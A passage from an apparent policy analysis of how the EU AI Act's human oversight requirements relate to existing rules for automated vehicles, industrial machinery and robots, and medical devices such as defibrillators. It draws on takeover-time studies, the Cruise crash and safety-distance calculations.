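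A driver monitoring system of the kind Regulation 171 requires might have helped Uber's operator, because it would have warned them during the journey. Such a system is better at detecting where drivers are looking than whether they are thinking about the road. Under Regulation 171, emergency braking should also remain available as a backup to the driver, whereas Uber's operator had almost no backup.

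### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 allows the driver to stop watching the road while an automated lane keeping system drives the car on motorways and similar roads. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but later amendments allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The driver must stay in the seat and be available to take over.

When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to resume control. The handover works as follows:

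1. The car signals the demand and keeps driving.
2. If the driver does not respond, it makes the signal more intense after four seconds at the latest.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, it may start a minimal risk manoeuvre once ten seconds have passed since the demand.
4. It slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops.

If the system can foresee an event that requires the driver to take over, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the takeover demand early enough for the vehicle to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. After a severe failure, the system can begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

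At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 metres while it brakes. The whole sequence takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve within its lane immediately and by itself, so the ten seconds are available only for problems that develop slowly.

The driver can also take over without a demand from the system, by braking harder than the system or by turning the steering wheel with enough force. The force threshold prevents the driver from taking over by accident, for example by brushing the wheel with a knee. But Regulation 157 allows the system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision.

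Regulation 152 lets the driver cancel the car's emergency braking. Under Regulation 157, the car can also cancel a driver's dangerous steering, which looks hard to reconcile with a strict reading of point (d) of Article 14(4). This rule is easier to defend as a way to reduce risk, because a driver who has been reading, hears an alarm and pulls at the wheel may not have seen the lorry in the next lane. But the system may be wrong about the danger, and the driver then has to overcome both the original error and the car's resistance.

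### How quickly drivers take over

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how drivers behave after doing something else for a while. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene. A car covers about 38 metres in that time at 50 km/h and nearly 100 metres at 130 km/h.

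Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was audible or vibrating, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device such as a phone or had been doing a task that required looking away from the road. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers in those conditions were much slower than average.

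The slowest drivers matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway at about 113 km/h and asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong. Drivers typically needed about 4.5 seconds when they had only been watching and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so the slowest response took more than twice the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

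Simulator results seem to carry over to real roads reasonably well. In *Transition to manual: Comparing simulator with on-road control transitions*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla on a public motorway using its Autopilot assistance. The road drivers generally resumed control faster, and their results correlated strongly with those from the simulator. But a sample of 12 is too small to reveal much about rare, very slow responses, and the researchers could not safely stage an emergency on a motorway.

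Drivers may also drive badly after they have taken hold of the wheel. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study in which 32 people had either five or seven seconds of warning before a hazard. With five seconds, they decided faster but generally drove worse. *Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control from a highly automated vehicle* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automated driving.

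As with operators' drills, the published times are probably optimistic, because the participants knew they would probably have to take over at some point. Ten seconds seems to be enough for most people to take control, but not for everybody, and some who do will drive badly at first. The minimal risk manoeuvre is therefore necessary even with a conscientious driver.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how likely the driver is to avoid the harm. For autonomous vehicles with nobody there to take over, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (June 2026) proposes replacing controllability with "transferability", the vehicle's own ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. Under this proposal, the fallback must also not create additional hazards for people inside or outside the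 vehicle.

The paper proposes that a success rate, such as a fallback working 99.9% of the time, should count as evidence of transferability only if developers specify the operating conditions, the type of fault, the situation on the road at that moment, the kind of manoeuvre and the time available. Developers would also record how long the car takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the safe state, where it stops, and how uncertain the success rate is. These requirements are far more demanding than those the takeover studies apply to drivers, but ISO 26262 does not yet include them.

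### Vehicles without a driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the main EU rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

The regulation assigns the whole dynamic driving task to the automated system. This task includes steering, braking and decisions such as when to change lanes, but not the choice of destination. The original definitions gave a timescale of milliseconds for steering and emergency braking, and of seconds for decisions about manoeuvres. The 2026 amendment removed these time references but did not change which tasks are assigned to the system.

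A manufacturer can include an operator on board or a remote intervention operator in the safety concept, but does not have to. The operator can:

- switch the automated system on or off
- ask it to start a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while the vehicle is stationary
- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask it to move the stationary vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h
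- change the route or the stopping points.

In all these cases, the operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. A remote operator may act only if it is safe to do so from a distance. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, cameras must show the inside and surroundings of the vehicle, and passengers must be able to call the operator. Passengers must also be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, whether or not there is a remote operator.

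The vehicle can stop without any of these people. It has to monitor itself for faults and recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, such as certain weather or a particular area. In either case it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless the fault still allows it to drive safely. It normally aims to slow at no more than 4 m/s² and to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. From 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. If a remote operator needed ten seconds to look at the cameras and understand the scene, the vehicle would already have stopped.

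People have a larger role after the vehicle has stopped. It may drive on only once the operator, the system's self-checks or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone, so the regulation does not guarantee that a person checks first.

Automated valet parking has had additional rules since an amendment of March 2026. The European Commission limits vehicles to 30 km/h while they park themselves and requires tests of the override. In one test, somebody outside the car overrides or deactivates the system while the car is moving. In another, a person inside uses the car's controls, after which driving continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". A person inside must therefore be able to intervene, but the manufacturer decides what the intervention does. The amendment also prepared for the end of the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type for valet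 parking, but the limit remained for other driverless vehicles.

Worldwide rules for driverless vehicles are close to taking effect. The UNECE forum in Geneva adopted them on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to make an assurance case, called a safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also adapted about ninety existing UN rules, partly to allow for cars without driver controls.

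UN Regulation 185, the version that allows countries to recognise each other's approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the text on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notification.

The new rules distinguish between automated driving with and without a fallback user, a person who has to resume control on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system with a fallback user has to check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle makes a controlled stop, much as under Regulation 157.

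The engineering society SAE was concerned that the draft could be read as setting a lower standard for stopping when there is no fallback user. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The quality of the stop matters more without a fallback user because nobody can improve it while it is happening.

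Germany had already given the remote person a legal role in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a natural person, called the "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. This person does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a broken-down van blocks its lane, it stops and may propose a manoeuvre to get around the obstacle. The supervisor examines the data and decides whether to allow the manoeuvre.

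German law also limits what the supervisor can do. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anybody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. It must also enter that condition if it loses the radio connection or the supervisor deactivates it. Deactivation therefore brings the vehicle to a controlled stop, which matches the safe-state condition in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act.

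### The Cruise crash

All these rules rest on the assumption that the vehicle's own fallback is safe. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested that assumption. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again.

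The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the incident for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. The system had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it carried out the fallback as designed. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

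Pulling over is usually safer than staying in a live lane, but in this crash it was a mistake to treat it as safe without knowing where the pedestrian was. The crash shows that a minimal risk manoeuvre can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so developers have to analyse it as a safety function with its own dangerous failures. A single crash does not establish how often such fallbacks fail.

EU rules would not clearly have prevented the Cruise car's manoeuvre. The 2022 regulation requires the system, after an accident, to aim to stop the vehicle and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is roughly what the Cruise car did. The European Commission defines the minimal risk condition as a stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash", which does not obviously cover a person already under the car. The general duty to give the highest priority to protecting human life would count against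 the manoeuvre, but a system cannot apply that duty to somebody it has failed to locate. Under the transferability proposal, by contrast, the manoeuvre would count as a failure because it created an additional hazard for somebody outside the vehicle.

A person with a stop button might not have helped either, because the dragging probably lasted only a few seconds. Under the EU rules, a passenger's stop request also only triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the car was already performing. A remote operator could deactivate the system, but would first have had to work out what it had got wrong.

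A better safeguard is to make the car stay where it is after any contact that might involve a person, until a human has looked at the camera images. In November 2023, after California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, the company changed its software so that its cars would remain stationary in a similar crash. Staying put can block a lane for several minutes and exposes the car to traffic from behind, but it gives a person time to make a decision that the car would otherwise have to make in an instant.

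### The abilities that drivers, passengers and remote staff have

Vehicle law already provides some of the abilities in Article 14(4), although none of these rules was written to implement them:

| System | Person | Ability | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Driver | Cancel the braking, point (d) | About a second at best, while the car is braking |
| Emergency braking | Driver | Switch the function off if there is a switch, point (e) | Before driving or at very low speed |
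| Supervised assistance | Driver | Monitor, override and switch off, points (a), (d) and (e) | Throughout the journey, with a delay of a second or more |
| Automated lane keeping | Driver | Take over, points (d) and (e) | At any time, but with at least ten seconds in a normal handover |
| Driverless vehicle | Passenger | Request a stop, point (e) | Seconds |
| Driverless vehicle | Remote operator or technical supervision | Request a stop or deactivate, point (e); approve or refuse a proposed manoeuvre, point (d) | Seconds for a stop, minutes for a manoeuvre |

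Point (e), the halt in a safe state, is the best covered, because the more automated vehicles can complete a stopping manoeuvre by themselves once a person requests it. Point (d) is less well covered, because a driver can cancel braking but often too late, and nobody can reverse a collision. No rule lets a person veto braking before it starts, which fits the proportionate reading of Article 14.

Points (a) to (c), on understanding the system, automation bias and interpreting outputs, depend mostly on the person. Regulation 171 uses warnings to address inattention, but a driver can watch the road and still trust the car too much. Private drivers are also not deployers under the AI Act, so no organisation would have to train them even if the Act applied to cars directly. A transport company could train its remote operators far more thoroughly.

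The Commission will probably have little to add on stop functions when it next adopts rules on an AI safety component in vehicles. It could do more for oversight by requiring a human check before a driverless vehicle moves again after hitting something, and by specifying what drivers need to know about the systems they supervise.

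## Machinery and robots

Article 14 was due to apply directly to AI safety components in industrial robots, forklifts and other machines, but in July 2026 the European Union put machinery on the same indirect route as vehicles. Machine builders' human oversight duties now depend on *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation's existing rules give people many ways to stop a machine but very few ways to override its safety functions.

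### The requirements the Commission has yet to write

The July amendment requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for designing machines. The additions must reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

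The Commission does not seem to have published a draft of the act yet. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reported in August that the Commission had launched a proposal, but that nobody knew precisely how it would carry over each requirement. Once the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission should adopt the act by about the end of March 2028. If it is late, nothing in the amendment makes Article 14 apply directly in the meantime.

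The move does not in itself delay protection, because medical devices, which are still directly subject to Article 14, have the same deadline. Unlike medical device companies, however, robot builders cannot yet read the requirement they will have to meet.

Until EU machinery law has its own AI standards, machine builders can use the AI Act's harmonised standards. A high-risk AI system that complies with them is presumed to meet the requirements for such systems in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. This is of little use so far because the standard on human oversight is still a draft. Annex III also has no specific requirement on overseeing high-risk AI yet, so it is unclear which requirement a robot builder who followed a finished oversight standard would be presumed to meet.

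### Control systems that learn

Parts of Annex III apply to every control system, whether or not it uses AI. Neither a fault in the system nor a foreseeable human error may lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment. Operators may not then change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, and neither may the machine, even while it is learning.

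The European Union adds three duties for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

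The duty to allow correction comes closest to Article 14, but the Machinery Regulation does not specify who corrects the machine or how quickly. The duty probably means that people must be able to correct behaviour the machine has learned, such as a shortcut that brings a robot arm too close to a walkway. "At all times" could also suggest a person ready to intervene in every movement. That reading is less likely because the correction is meant to keep the machine "inherently safe", and elsewhere in Annex III this phrase describes a machine's design, which comes before guards and warnings in the order of protective measures.

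Whether these three duties cover an ordinary AI camera depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which industry representatives regard as unsettled, according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on machinery safety. Manufacturers often train a model, test it and then leave it unchanged while the product is in use. A camera with a fixed model has to meet all three duties if the term includes any behaviour that came from machine learning, but none of them if it covers only systems that keep learning in use.

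The same phrase affects who checks the product. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning need an independent conformity assessment. Manufacturers of other devices that detect people, which are on a separate list, can assess them internally if they follow harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. The narrow interpretation would therefore let some manufacturers avoid independent assessment of a model that nobody can fully specify. A fixed model is at least easier to test, because the manufacturer ships the same model it tested.

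### The remote supervisor

The Machinery Regulation's most detailed oversight rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, such as weeding robots and warehouse pallet carriers. In autonomous mode, these machines perform their essential safety functions without constant human involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, they must work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both.

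Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that connects it to a remote person, the supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether it is safely positioned. It must also alert the supervisor to present or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention.

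The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, similarly describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts and can stop and restart the robot.

The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even while it carries out a remote order, so the supervisor cannot switch off obstacle detection or send the robot past somebody standing in its way. If the supervisor of a weeding robot presses "start" while a child is crouching in front of it, the robot should stay where it is. German law on driverless vehicles has a similar rule for manoeuvres that would endanger somebody.

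The supervisor's actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting and moving the machine, but the wording also covers stopping it, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose video link has frozen from stopping the robot. Other provisions reduce the danger by requiring that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation and that protective devices either remain fully effective or trigger a stop. The Commission could still clarify the point for AI systems when it adds to Annex III.

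### How the duties compare with Article 14

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Nearest duties in the Machinery Regulation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | The supervisor's view and alerts; instructions on remaining risks; a way for users to test safety functions | Well for autonomous mobile machines, less well for fixed robots |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No mention of the bias; designers must avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | Poorly |
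| (c) Interpret the output | Clear information that does not overload the operator; where relevant, machines that communicate what they are about to do and why | Well |
| (d) Not use, disregard, override or reverse the output | The supervisor's stop and start; work with a protective device disabled, under strict conditions | Partly |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | A normal stop control, an emergency stop on most machines, and the supervisor's stop | Very well |

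On point (b), machinery law aims to make safety depend less on human attention, whereas the AI Act aims to make people aware that their attention may fail. Bainbridge's account of monitoring supports the machinery approach. But that approach does little for a worker who has watched a robot stop hundreds of times and now walks towards it without looking. A warning about automation bias in the overseer's training would not help either if this worker is not the overseer.

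Point (d) will be the hardest for the Commission to carry over. If it copied the wording and applied it strictly, supervisors would need the power to override safety stops, which would contradict the rule that the machine performs its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. But the Commission only has to "reflect" Article 14, and the abilities in that article apply "as appropriate and proportionate". It could reasonably decide that it is enough for supervisors to be able to stop a machine, restart it and withdraw it from service.

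### A camera that stops a robot

Suppose that a robot arm works without a fence, and an AI camera stops it when a person approaches. The camera has to detect the person far enough away for the arm to stop before they reach it. ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning such safeguards, gives the minimum distance. In the current edition, from 2024, the formula is:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance.
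- K is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking.
- T is the total time from detection until the robot has stopped.
- D_DS allows for how far the person can reach past the point of detection.
- Z covers additional factors, such as measurement errors.

If the camera, the model and the controller take 0.2 seconds and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake, T is 0.5 seconds. The person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m in that time. If the two allowances add 1.2 m, the separation distance is 2 m. If the arm can reach 1.5 m in every direction, the camera has to cover a circle with a radius of 3.5 m.

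A provider might want somebody to confirm each stop, or want the model to detect a person in three consecutive images before it stops the arm. At ten images a second, waiting for two more images delays the stop by 0.2 seconds.

| Arrangement | Total time | Distance walked | Separation distance | Protected floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera stops the robot after one image | 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 2.0 m | 38 m² |
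| The camera waits for three images | 0.7 s | 1.1 m | 2.3 m | 46 m² |
| A person confirms within one second | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 3.6 m | 82 m² |
| A person confirms within five seconds | 5.5 s | 8.8 m | 10.0 m | 415 m² |

One second of human confirmation adds 1.6 m to the safety distance and more than doubles the floor area. Someone who has to look at a screen first would more realistically need five seconds, and the resulting area would take up most of a small workshop.

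Requiring human confirmation would make the robot cell both larger and more dangerous. The extra floor space compensates for a slow response but not for a missed one. If the person confirming misses one request in ten, as HSE typically assumes for an operator, then one time in ten somebody reaches a robot that is still moving, however large the protected area is.

An overseer can still do useful work before and after a stop, when a few extra seconds cost only production time.

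The Machinery Regulation normally requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine. In automatic mode, the machine may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. If the restart relies on an AI camera, meeting that condition depends on the model detecting everyone who is still inside the robot cell. The model may miss a technician kneeling behind a fixture, whereas a colleague who walks round the cell before pressing the reset button would probably find them. If the robot stops 30 times a shift and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take ten minutes per shift. The greater difficulty is that a colleague who has found the cell empty 29 times may not look properly the thirtieth time.

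An overseer may enlarge the protected area around a robot at any time, for instance when visitors are in the hall, but may not shrink it below what the manufacturer's risk assessment allows. If space is short, they can slow the robot instead. At half speed, with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3, which shortens the separation distance by 0.24 m.

Annex III requires designs that let users test safety functions where applicable. A worker could push a dummy into the zone at the start of each shift and check that the arm stops. The test would reveal a dead camera on the first day, but a model that misses one person in 500 could easily pass it for a year. The overseer would need reports of late stops and near misses to find that problem, and the authority to take the robot out of service without asking a production manager.

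### Muting and defeating safeguards

Machines sometimes have to suspend their own protection. A light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, would also stop it each time a pallet came out. Designers therefore include muting in the safety design. The control system automatically suspends the protection for a short time while other sensors confirm that a pallet is passing, and then automatically restores it.

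Technicians may also need to work close to a moving machine, for example to teach a robot arm a new path. If this means disabling a protective device, the European Union requires the mode selector to do four things at once:

- disable all other operating modes
- allow dangerous movements only while somebody holds down a control
- allow those movements only in reduced-risk conditions, such as low speed
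- prevent anybody from starting a dangerous movement by triggering a sensor.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector has to activate other protective measures that make the area safe to work in. In this controlled form of override, the technician works without automatic protection, but the robot moves slowly and stops as soon as they let go of the control.

Defeating a safeguard means putting it out of action in a way the designer did not intend, for instance by taping a magnet to a door switch so that the machine registers an open door as closed. A 2006 survey by HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, indicated that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were permanently or temporarily defeated. The survey is twenty years old and covers one industry in one country, so it cannot establish how common the practice is around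 modern robots. But even a much lower rate would matter more than most improvements to the device, because a defeated safeguard provides no protection.

People usually defeat safeguards to get their work done, for example to clear a jam, see the workpiece, set up a tool or keep up with a production target. Under the Machinery Regulation, protective devices must not be easy to bypass. The Regulation also addresses the reasons people bypass them, by requiring that the devices obstruct the view as little as possible and, if possible, allow essential maintenance without anyone disabling them.

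False stops are likely to be the main reason teams interfere with AI cameras. If the camera stops the robot for no reason 20 times a shift and each stop lasts two minutes, the team loses 40 minutes. Suppose that waiting for three images before stopping the robot prevents 18 of those stops. The team then has far less reason to interfere with the camera, but the robot needs another 0.3 m of floor space on every side to allow for the delay. Before the Tempe crash, Uber relied on an operator to cover a similar delay.

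People may also be able to defeat a camera in new ways. Covering the lens should stop the robot, because the failure of a protective device has to stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. Fixing a photograph of the empty cell in front of the lens might not stop it, unless the designer has planned for this. Machines must collect evidence of changes to their safety software and its configuration, which should reveal that somebody disabled the camera through a menu but would not reveal the photograph. A supervisor who walks past the cell once a day could notice the photograph immediately.

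### The dispute between unions and machine builders

Machine builders object to two sets of duties for one product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people, to which both laws could have applied. After the July change, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Industry welcomed the change, according to a government note submitted to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

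The builders are right that machinery law and the AI Act define a safety component differently. Under machinery law, it is something a company sells separately, whereas under the AI Act, a camera that a manufacturer builds into its own robot also counts. The July amendment does not remove this problem, because the AI Act's definition still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk.

Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork and that its safeguards for machinery are now uncertain. The amendment's preamble partly supports them. In recital 37, the European Union describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and explains that manufacturers can include AI risk checks in their existing procedures. In recital 42, it gives possible overlaps as its reason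 to move machinery.

The Machinery Regulation does contain equivalent AI-specific obligations, namely its duties for self-evolving control systems, so Ståhl and Romani go too far when they write that it has none. They are right that it has nothing comparable on training data or bias. This gap could affect physical safety too, for example if a camera system were trained on images that included few people in wheelchairs.

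The main example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage and the driver stops the truck just in time. No record exists that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why the system failed. No safety engineer would object to the protection the driver adds here. The missing record is the more serious complaint. Even where the Machinery Regulation requires a record, it serves only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The Commission could improve oversight considerably by also giving employers and safety representatives access to these records.

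The two sides had already disagreed over timing. According to ETUC's reply, several industry associations asked a Commission expert group to postpone the independent assessment of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to machinery law settled the topic. They also wanted the rules on protection against tampering and on logging safety software to wait until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. ETUC strongly opposed both requests, and the July amendment included neither delay. Builders can hardly book an assessment for "self-evolving" systems without knowing which of their products are included. But a delay tied to an unfinished guide has no fixed end, and a clear definition would solve the problem sooner.

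Ståhl and Romani also insist that those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not workers, must be responsible for new risks. The July amendment leaves a gap in deployers' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, will not apply to AI safety components in machinery, and it is not among the articles the Commission has to reflect. Employers keep their general duties under workplace safety law, and member states may set their own rules to protect people who use machines. Without such rules, a factory could buy a robot designed for human oversight and have no specific duty to appoint anyone to oversee it.

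## Medical devices

Of the three product groups, only medical devices fall under Article 14 directly. For cars and machines, the Commission can adapt the requirement before any manufacturer has to follow it. The maker of a medical device with a high-risk AI system must comply with the text as written from 2 August 2028, including the power to override in point (d) and the stop function in point (e). The conflict is sharpest here partly because some devices keep people alive by acting within seconds, and the only person nearby may be unconscious, asleep or an untrained passer-by.

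### What the device authorities expect

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national device authorities, and its counterpart under the AI Act, the AI Board, endorsed MDCG 2025-6, a guide to how the medical device rules and the AI Act apply together. The guide is not binding and does not express the Commission's official position.

According to MDCG (2025), all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, and a few in class I, need the third-party assessment that can make a product's AI high-risk. The Medical Device Regulation puts automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems in class III, the highest class, so they are high-risk if they contain AI. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use do not become high-risk in this way, so a hospital could write its own software for reading X-rays and use it without meeting Article 14.

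The guide treats human oversight partly as a way of reducing risk. It ranks measures in much the same order as Article 9(5), with safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and safety information last.

Under the MDCG guide, the software of a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk, a limit that Article 14 does not spell out. For example, stopping a robot that has cut a blood vessel and is about to seal it would leave the patient bleeding. The guide also recommends that manufacturers allow intervention in critical decisions. Manufacturers can follow both recommendations if the surgeon decides whether the robot starts a step, and the robot then finishes any step that would be dangerous to abandon.

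This is good evidence for the proportionate reading of Article 14, because it comes from the authorities that supervise devices. But it is one sentence in an FAQ, and the Court of Justice could disagree. A manufacturer who relies on it still has to show in the risk assessment that intervening would be more dangerous than letting the system continue.

### Whether Article 14 will keep applying directly

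Two legislative changes could weaken the direct link before or soon after it takes effect. The first is a revision of the device regulations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which now covers cars and machinery. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the Commission would then have to take the high-risk requirements into account when adopting further acts under device law. This is the weaker obligation that applies to cars. A Commission speaker quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, said the aim was to avoid duplication and keep device law as the primary framework.

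The July amendment did not include this change. MedTech Europe, the industry association, reports that Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into sector law, but that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. The association now sees the revision of the device rules as the way to reopen the question.

The proposal to limit the AI Act's application to medical devices may succeed. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says that several national delegations support this, although some want the Commission to have additional powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and the full Parliament aims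 to vote early in 2027.

TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies, had warned of a "sector exit" in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. On the day of the committee's vote, it again criticised exemptions from the AI Act as a new risk to patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, so they have an interest in the outcome, but doctors object too. The German Medical Association (2026) wants the legislators to drop the move or write the high-risk requirements and the deployer duties of Article 26 into device law. The second option would preserve human oversight better than the solution for machinery, which omits Article 26.

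Delegated acts due by 2 August 2027 may also limit individual AI Act duties where device law protects people at least as well. This power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use these acts to release a hospital from its duty under Article 26 to assign competent people to oversee a system.

The Commission would probably find it hard to set Article 14 aside completely. Device law requires alarms, protection against dangerous doses of energy or medicine, and designs that reduce user error. These rules cover much of points (a), (c) and (e) of Article 14(4). But device law does not mention automation bias and contains no general power to override an output, so it has little that is equivalent to points (b) and (d).

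### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers and pumps no blood. A defibrillator can restore a normal rhythm with an electric shock. *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1993) modelled the effect of delay on people who had collapsed with this rhythm. Immediate treatment would have saved 67%, and survival fell by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without chest compressions, a shock or advanced care. The American Heart Association uses a figure of 7 to 10% a minute for patients who receive no compressions while waiting for a shock. At that rate, if someone took ten seconds to confirm the machine's decision, between one and two more patients in every hundred would die.

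A public defibrillator reads the heart rhythm through two pads on the chest and charges only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. On a semi-automatic model, the rescuer then presses a button to deliver the shock, and can withhold it by not pressing the button. A fully automatic model gives a warning and delivers the shock by itself, so the rescuer would have to switch the device off or pull off a pad to prevent the shock.

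Requiring a rescuer to press the shock button is a poor check on the defibrillator's diagnosis, because most rescuers could not interpret a heart trace even if the device displayed one. The American Heart Association statement *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation* (Kerber et al., 1997) recommended that devices detect more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation and wrongly advise a shock in fewer than 1% of normal rhythms, an accuracy that a passer-by could not improve on. Human confirmation is useful against a different hazard, because the rescuer can see whether somebody is touching the patient, which the pads cannot reliably detect.

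Some people at high risk of cardiac arrest wear a defibrillator in a vest. The vest sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock, and the wearer can postpone the shock by holding down two buttons. This is an unusually good override because a wearer who can respond is conscious and does not need an immediate shock. In *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*, Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) assigned 1,524 people to wear a vest after a heart attack. Over 90 days, 20 received an appropriate shock and nine an inappropriate one. False activations were therefore common enough that wearers need a way to cancel them, but the buttons evidently did not prevent all of them.

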